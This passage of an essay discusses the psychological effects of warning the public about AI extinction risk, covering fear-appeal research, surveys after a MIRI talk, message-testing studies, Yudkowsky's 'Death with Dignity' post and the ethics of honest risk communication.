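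Some changes of plan are more reasonable. Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at buying property in the countryside. A researcher who does this may be distressed, or may have decided that a modest chance of disaster makes a house in the country worth having. An observer would need to know how likely the disaster was and whether the house would help before calling this harm.

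In the psychotherapist's other cases, believing that AI may be extremely dangerous seems to be only part of the reason for the distress. A student works on nothing but AI safety until he burns out. A graduate applies to one organisation after another, and they all turn him down. A scientist who lives far from the field's main centres has nobody to talk to about it, and his family is politely uninterested. The belief helps to explain why all three care so much, but overwork, rejection and loneliness would hurt them in any small, competitive profession. The therapist also altered details to protect the clients, so the cases illustrate patterns but cannot show how often they occur.

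In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), an essay about what her organisation had learned from its own work, Salamon had suggested how the belief itself might unsettle people. She had seen people become disoriented as they began to take seriously the idea that AI might transform or end the world. Most of us rely on common-sense beliefs that we have never had to justify, such as that it is worth keeping up with friends or finishing a degree. Someone who accepts that the future may look nothing like the past can start to doubt all of these beliefs at once, including those that the argument about AI gives no reason to doubt.

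The essay's title distinguishes "revealing" problems, which help people see the world more clearly as they work on them, from "masking" problems, which train people to obscure it from themselves or others. Working out what an advanced AI might do can be revealing, but working out how to get a reluctant friend to accept the answer can easily become masking. Salamon compares the friend's resistance to an immune system. It may be blocking a true conclusion, but it also protects the friend from many bad arguments, and a persuader who learns to switch it off leaves the friend less able to judge the next strange idea. On this account, some of the harm comes from the methods of persuasion rather than the information. Salamon still wanted people to be able to think about such scenarios, while keeping their ordinary decency and good sense.

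Her evidence is her own impressions, mostly of people who had sought out her organisation or its circle, and some of them may have been unsettled before they arrived. But her description is specific enough to test. A researcher could follow people who take up the subject, record whether they give up friends, savings or courses of study, and compare them with similar people who take up something else.

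People have faced news of humanity's eventual end before. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, uses "existential mood" for the outlook that a society forms from its assumptions about whether extinction is possible, likely or near. In the early 1850s physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and saw that it implied that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable. Torres traces the gloom that followed through H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* and a 1903 essay in which Bertrand Russell predicted that all human achievement would be buried under the ruins of the universe. The information was true, which makes this a better candidate for a mindset hazard than most. But essayists and novelists are unusually good at expressing gloom, and their books show little about how their readers felt. The physicists' catastrophe was also extremely far off, whereas Hubinger's could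 arrive before today's primary school children are adults.

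## How should people who think AI is dangerous say so?

People who hear that AI may kill everyone might be able to act on the warning, unlike the dying mother in Bostrom's example, who could do nothing about her son's death. Much of the argument over how to warn people about AI depends on whether they can do anything about the danger.

### Reasons to say it plainly

One reason to tell people about the danger is so they can plan. Many people took the Huntington's test for this reason, and someone who takes the risk from AI seriously might have children sooner or save less for old age. But this reason is weaker for extinction than for illness. A woman with the Huntington's gene can arrange her care and provide for a family who will outlive her. If AI killed everyone, there would be nobody left to provide for, and no one can say when that might happen.

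People can also act together. Governments could regulate AI companies or stop some kinds of research, but they may not do so unless voters care. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that when the public ranks an issue low, politicians mostly follow elites and institutions. They think AI is one of these issues, and that the technology lobby will get its way unless many people object.

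Honesty is a third reason, and it applies even if nobody can do anything about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if good people lie about the danger to keep others calm, their words stop carrying information, and they can no longer coordinate with one another. Reassuring silence has a similar effect. If AI researchers sound calm whether or not they think things are fine, the public learns nothing from their calm. An exception to honesty for frightening news is especially dangerous, because someone who hides a 10% risk to spare people's feelings has even more reason to hide a 50% risk.

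### Reasons to hold back

A warning distresses each person who hears it, but its benefit depends on what thousands of other people do. A nurse who reads Hubinger's estimate can sign a petition or write to her representative, but the chance that doing so will change anything is tiny. So the warning may feel to her much like the letter about the dead son.

The Alzheimer's researchers could screen their volunteers, but a public warning, such as a newspaper article, also reaches people whom a clinic would have turned away.

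Warnings can also paralyze people. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short explanation of an essay by Yudkowsky, describes people who care about humanity's survival but think nothing they can do has a decent chance of securing it. Such people often do nothing instead of doing whatever has the best chance. If a warning makes a talented researcher give up, it has made the danger slightly worse.

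These are better reasons to speak carefully than to stay silent. The warnings have already been on the BBC, so one more speaker's silence spares people very little. Paralysis is a problem mainly when listeners come away believing that nothing will help, and a speaker who thinks something will help can say so.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A campaign warns a million people, who each lose, on average, the equivalent of one good week of life. Most are barely affected, but a few are ill for months. The total loss is a million weeks, or about 19,000 years. In an extinction, 8 billion people would lose about 40 years each, or 320 billion years in total, not counting anyone who would have been born later. The campaign therefore does more good than harm if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 19,000 in 320 billion, or about one in 17 million.

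If the distress were ten times worse, the break-even point would move to one in 1.7 million, which wouldn't change the conclusion for someone who thinks public pressure could cut the risk by one percentage point.

Across a wide range of assumptions about distress, whether the campaign makes a catastrophe more or less likely matters far more than how much distress it causes. If the campaign doesn't change the risk, 19,000 years are lost with no benefit. If it raises the risk by one in a million, perhaps because good researchers despair or a government decides to race for such a powerful technology, the expected loss is another 320,000 years. Unfortunately, nobody can observe a one-in-a-million change in risk or tell whether it was up or down.

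A calculation that uses 8 billion lives to excuse almost any amount of misery is suspicious. It would also excuse frightening people with exaggerations if exaggerations produced more pressure. A speaker who cares about honesty has to treat it as a limit separate from the calculation.

### Does fear make people act?

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. The best-known theory is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, which *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger* traces back to several older theories. In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems trivial, she ignores the warning. If it frightens her, she judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether she can take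 it.

Her response depends on that second judgement. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* calls the two possible responses danger control and fear control. A smoker who believes that quitting would help, and that she can do it, controls the danger by quitting. A smoker who is sure she would fail controls her fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that doctors exaggerate. If Witte is right, warning people that AI may kill them without giving them anything to do about it should lead many of them to dismiss the warning.

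In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues tested this and other theories by combining 248 samples totalling over 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. As Witte predicted, messages that told people how to protect themselves worked better (0.43) than messages that did not (0.21). But messages without this advice still worked a little, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which frightening messages backfired.

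Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a gloomier conclusion with much stricter criteria for including studies. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did, and only six qualified. In those six, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations.

Six studies are very few, but Peters, Ruiter and Kok were right to insist on measures of behaviour, because it is easier to change what people say than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and there the frightening version made no difference. Fear can also have unintended effects. *Misinformation lingers in memory*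 describes an experiment in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

It is hard to know how far any of this applies to AI. A vaccine protects the person who takes it, whatever her neighbours do, but nothing a person can do alone protects her from extinction in the same way. The closest thing is a single act such as voting or signing a petition. *There is something to fear* (2015), the University of Illinois' summary of results by Tannenbaum and colleagues, reports that fear works better for one-off actions than for repeated ones. But the nurse on the bus may be sure that she can sign a petition and equally sure that it won't help. These reviews are also about persuasion, so a message could succeed by their standards and still leave people miserable for a month.

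### Experiments with warnings about AI

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who were surveyed both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

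| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most and also gained the most confidence in their answers. This may be because the arguments are good, or because people who have heard few objections are easy to persuade. There were only ten experts, too few to tell which explanation is right, and only two of them changed their estimates. There was no comparison group, one of the two investigators was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares did not ask how anyone felt, so we can't tell from the survey whether the extra six points distressed anyone.

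Some critics think that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply to these critics, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for such a distraction among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

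The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which every group rated as more likely than a catastrophe. The second experiment gave weak evidence that the headlines made present harms seem less serious, but the third, with 4,800 people, did not confirm it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that governments and funders could still be distracted even if individual readers aren't. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about feelings toward AI in one experiment, but did not report the answers in their main text.

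Johanna Roniger measured emotions in an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She wrote three articles about the risk from AI: one frightening, one hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one that moved from fear to hope. Three groups each read one article, and a fourth served as a control. The frightening article raised the perceived risk most. Of its readers, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", against 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

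The pattern was different for regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Its readers were more likely to think regulation would work and to find the article credible. This is roughly what Witte would expect. Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks. Roniger calls the work "highly imperfect", and since she wrote only one article of each kind, something other than emotion may explain the differences. She also recorded people's feelings straight after they read the article, so her results don't show how long any fear lasted.

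Stronger feelings do not always lead to action. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues report a trial in which 1,654 American parents read about two possible climates in 2050. Some read a dry report, while others read a letter from an imaginary person living in 2050 or from their own child as an adult. Both kinds of letter made parents feel more for people in the future, but neither made them more likely to support climate policies or to donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

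One possible reason is that parents who read the letters thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did. The letters may have weakened their belief that action would succeed while strengthening their wish that it would. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned that analysis, so this explanation is tentative. The letters also did not make parents more fearful than the report did, so the trial tests empathy rather than fear.

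### Talking about jobs and children instead

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to say much less about extinction. They asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

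Trippenbach and colleagues think this happens partly because people avoid reminders of death, and partly because nothing in ordinary experience is comparable to an AI takeover. They propose building public demand for regulation around harms people can easily picture, and they expect this to help reduce the larger risks too.

The ranking is useful to someone with room for only one message, but a message can rank below five others and still persuade people. Participants judged which messages would move them to act, and nobody checked whether they acted. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Even a successful campaign about jobs might produce retraining schemes, which would do nothing to stop an AI that humans cannot control.

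The change also wouldn't necessarily spare anyone distress. Trippenbach and colleagues' evidence includes the surge of public interest after news stories linked chatbots to teenagers' suicides, a subject that may upset parents more than the end of the world does.

There is also a problem of honesty. Trippenbach and colleagues believe the extinction risk is real and say so in their opening paragraph. A campaigner who shares that belief but talks only about jobs tells no lies, but her audience will assume that jobs worry her most, and may feel cheated when they learn otherwise. Using stories about suicides is also a problem, because Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that vivid cases lead people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, and recommend the stories partly for that reason.

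Choosing a subject that suits the audience is not deceptive in itself. A doctor can talk to a smoker about breathlessness before she mentions cancer. She becomes deceptive if the smoker asks what worries her most and she still says breathlessness. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners gain little from such evasions, because people who read about extinction went on worrying about present harms. A speaker can begin with jobs and still say she fears something worse.

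### "Death with dignity"

Yudkowsky took the opposite approach on 1 April 2022, when he announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, so people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The title was a joke, but most of the post was serious.

He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of surviving to the chance of not surviving. Doubling the odds adds one point, so going from a 1% chance to 2% adds about as much as going from 50% to 67%. The measure ranks projects in the same order as the chance of survival does, but it changes how an improvement feels to someone who thinks the odds are terrible, because a gain of one percentage point no longer looks negligible.

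Yudkowsky also answered people who thought he should keep quiet. He wrote that he had tried for a while not to panic anyone, and it had not worked. He opposed lying to keep people's spirits up, and equally opposed running through the streets wailing, which would make the belief look foolish. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" he replies, and leaves readers to decide which mental world to live in. This is a strange device for someone so committed to plain speaking, but it gave frightened readers what he called an easy line of retreat.

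Readers reacted in very different ways. One said that the post had brought them to tears and asked how to cope with it. Another found it healthy to stop pretending that success was likely, and described a more grounded life as "more fun and joyful". A third, in one of the most popular replies, rejected the idea of dying with dignity as equivalent to giving up, and resolved to make a plan and get to work.

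Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument but objected to his slogan about dying with dignity, which reminded him of terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which unlikely draws could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come. He thought the strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mood differed. In the comments, he added that a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation.

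Commenters warned that his version could be dangerous too, because someone who wrongly believes that humanity has only one way left to survive may talk himself into a reckless plan. A card player knows what is left in the deck, but nobody knows every way humanity might survive. Ladish agreed that this was a real concern, but thought that too few people trying to make good plans was the bigger problem.

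The responses to the post show that the same words can dishearten one reader and steady another, even on a forum where most people already knew the arguments. But one discouraged researcher and a few dozen comments aren't enough to tell whether the post did more harm than good. Yudkowsky's pessimism doesn't remove the practical case for speaking, because someone who rounds humanity's chances down to 0% can still believe that a warning would improve them by more than one in 17 million. MIRI itself went on to warn more people, moving its main effort from technical research to public communication and policy, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024).

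### Wording, setting and support

The best-supported approach is to tell people what could be done and why it might work. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results favour this in general, and Roniger's suggest the same for AI regulation. But a speaker should only offer hope that she has. She should say that an international agreement would halve the risk if she believes it, but not just to make her audience feel better.

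The case for vivid detail is weaker. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in three countries read stories about harm from AI, and stories with individual victims raised concern more than statistics did. That supports using such stories if the only goal is to raise concern. But the climate letters show that a more moving message doesn't always produce more action, and describing how everyone might die adds an evocation hazard to the news itself. A speaker can give the probability, the reasons for it and the proposed remedy without describing the deaths.

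Most of the evidence about setting comes from medicine, where people who chose to learn their genetic risks usually coped well. A public lecture with a plain title gives people a similar choice, and the Harvard audience could also hear objections and ask questions. People who see a headline on their phone get neither that choice nor a discussion. This is a reason to state the basic claim openly but put the most detailed and frightening material where people go looking for it.

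Support has the least evidence behind it. The Alzheimer's volunteers had counselling, but for AI there are only individual accounts, such as the one from the anxious woman whose therapist dismissed her fear. A climate activist who replied to Yudkowsky wrote that her movement had reduced burnout by treating it as a practical problem, with training and with work that each member could keep up for years. She added that optimism had proved unnecessary. She reported no measurements of the improvement, but speakers risk little by staying after a talk to answer questions and by knowing where to send someone in distress.
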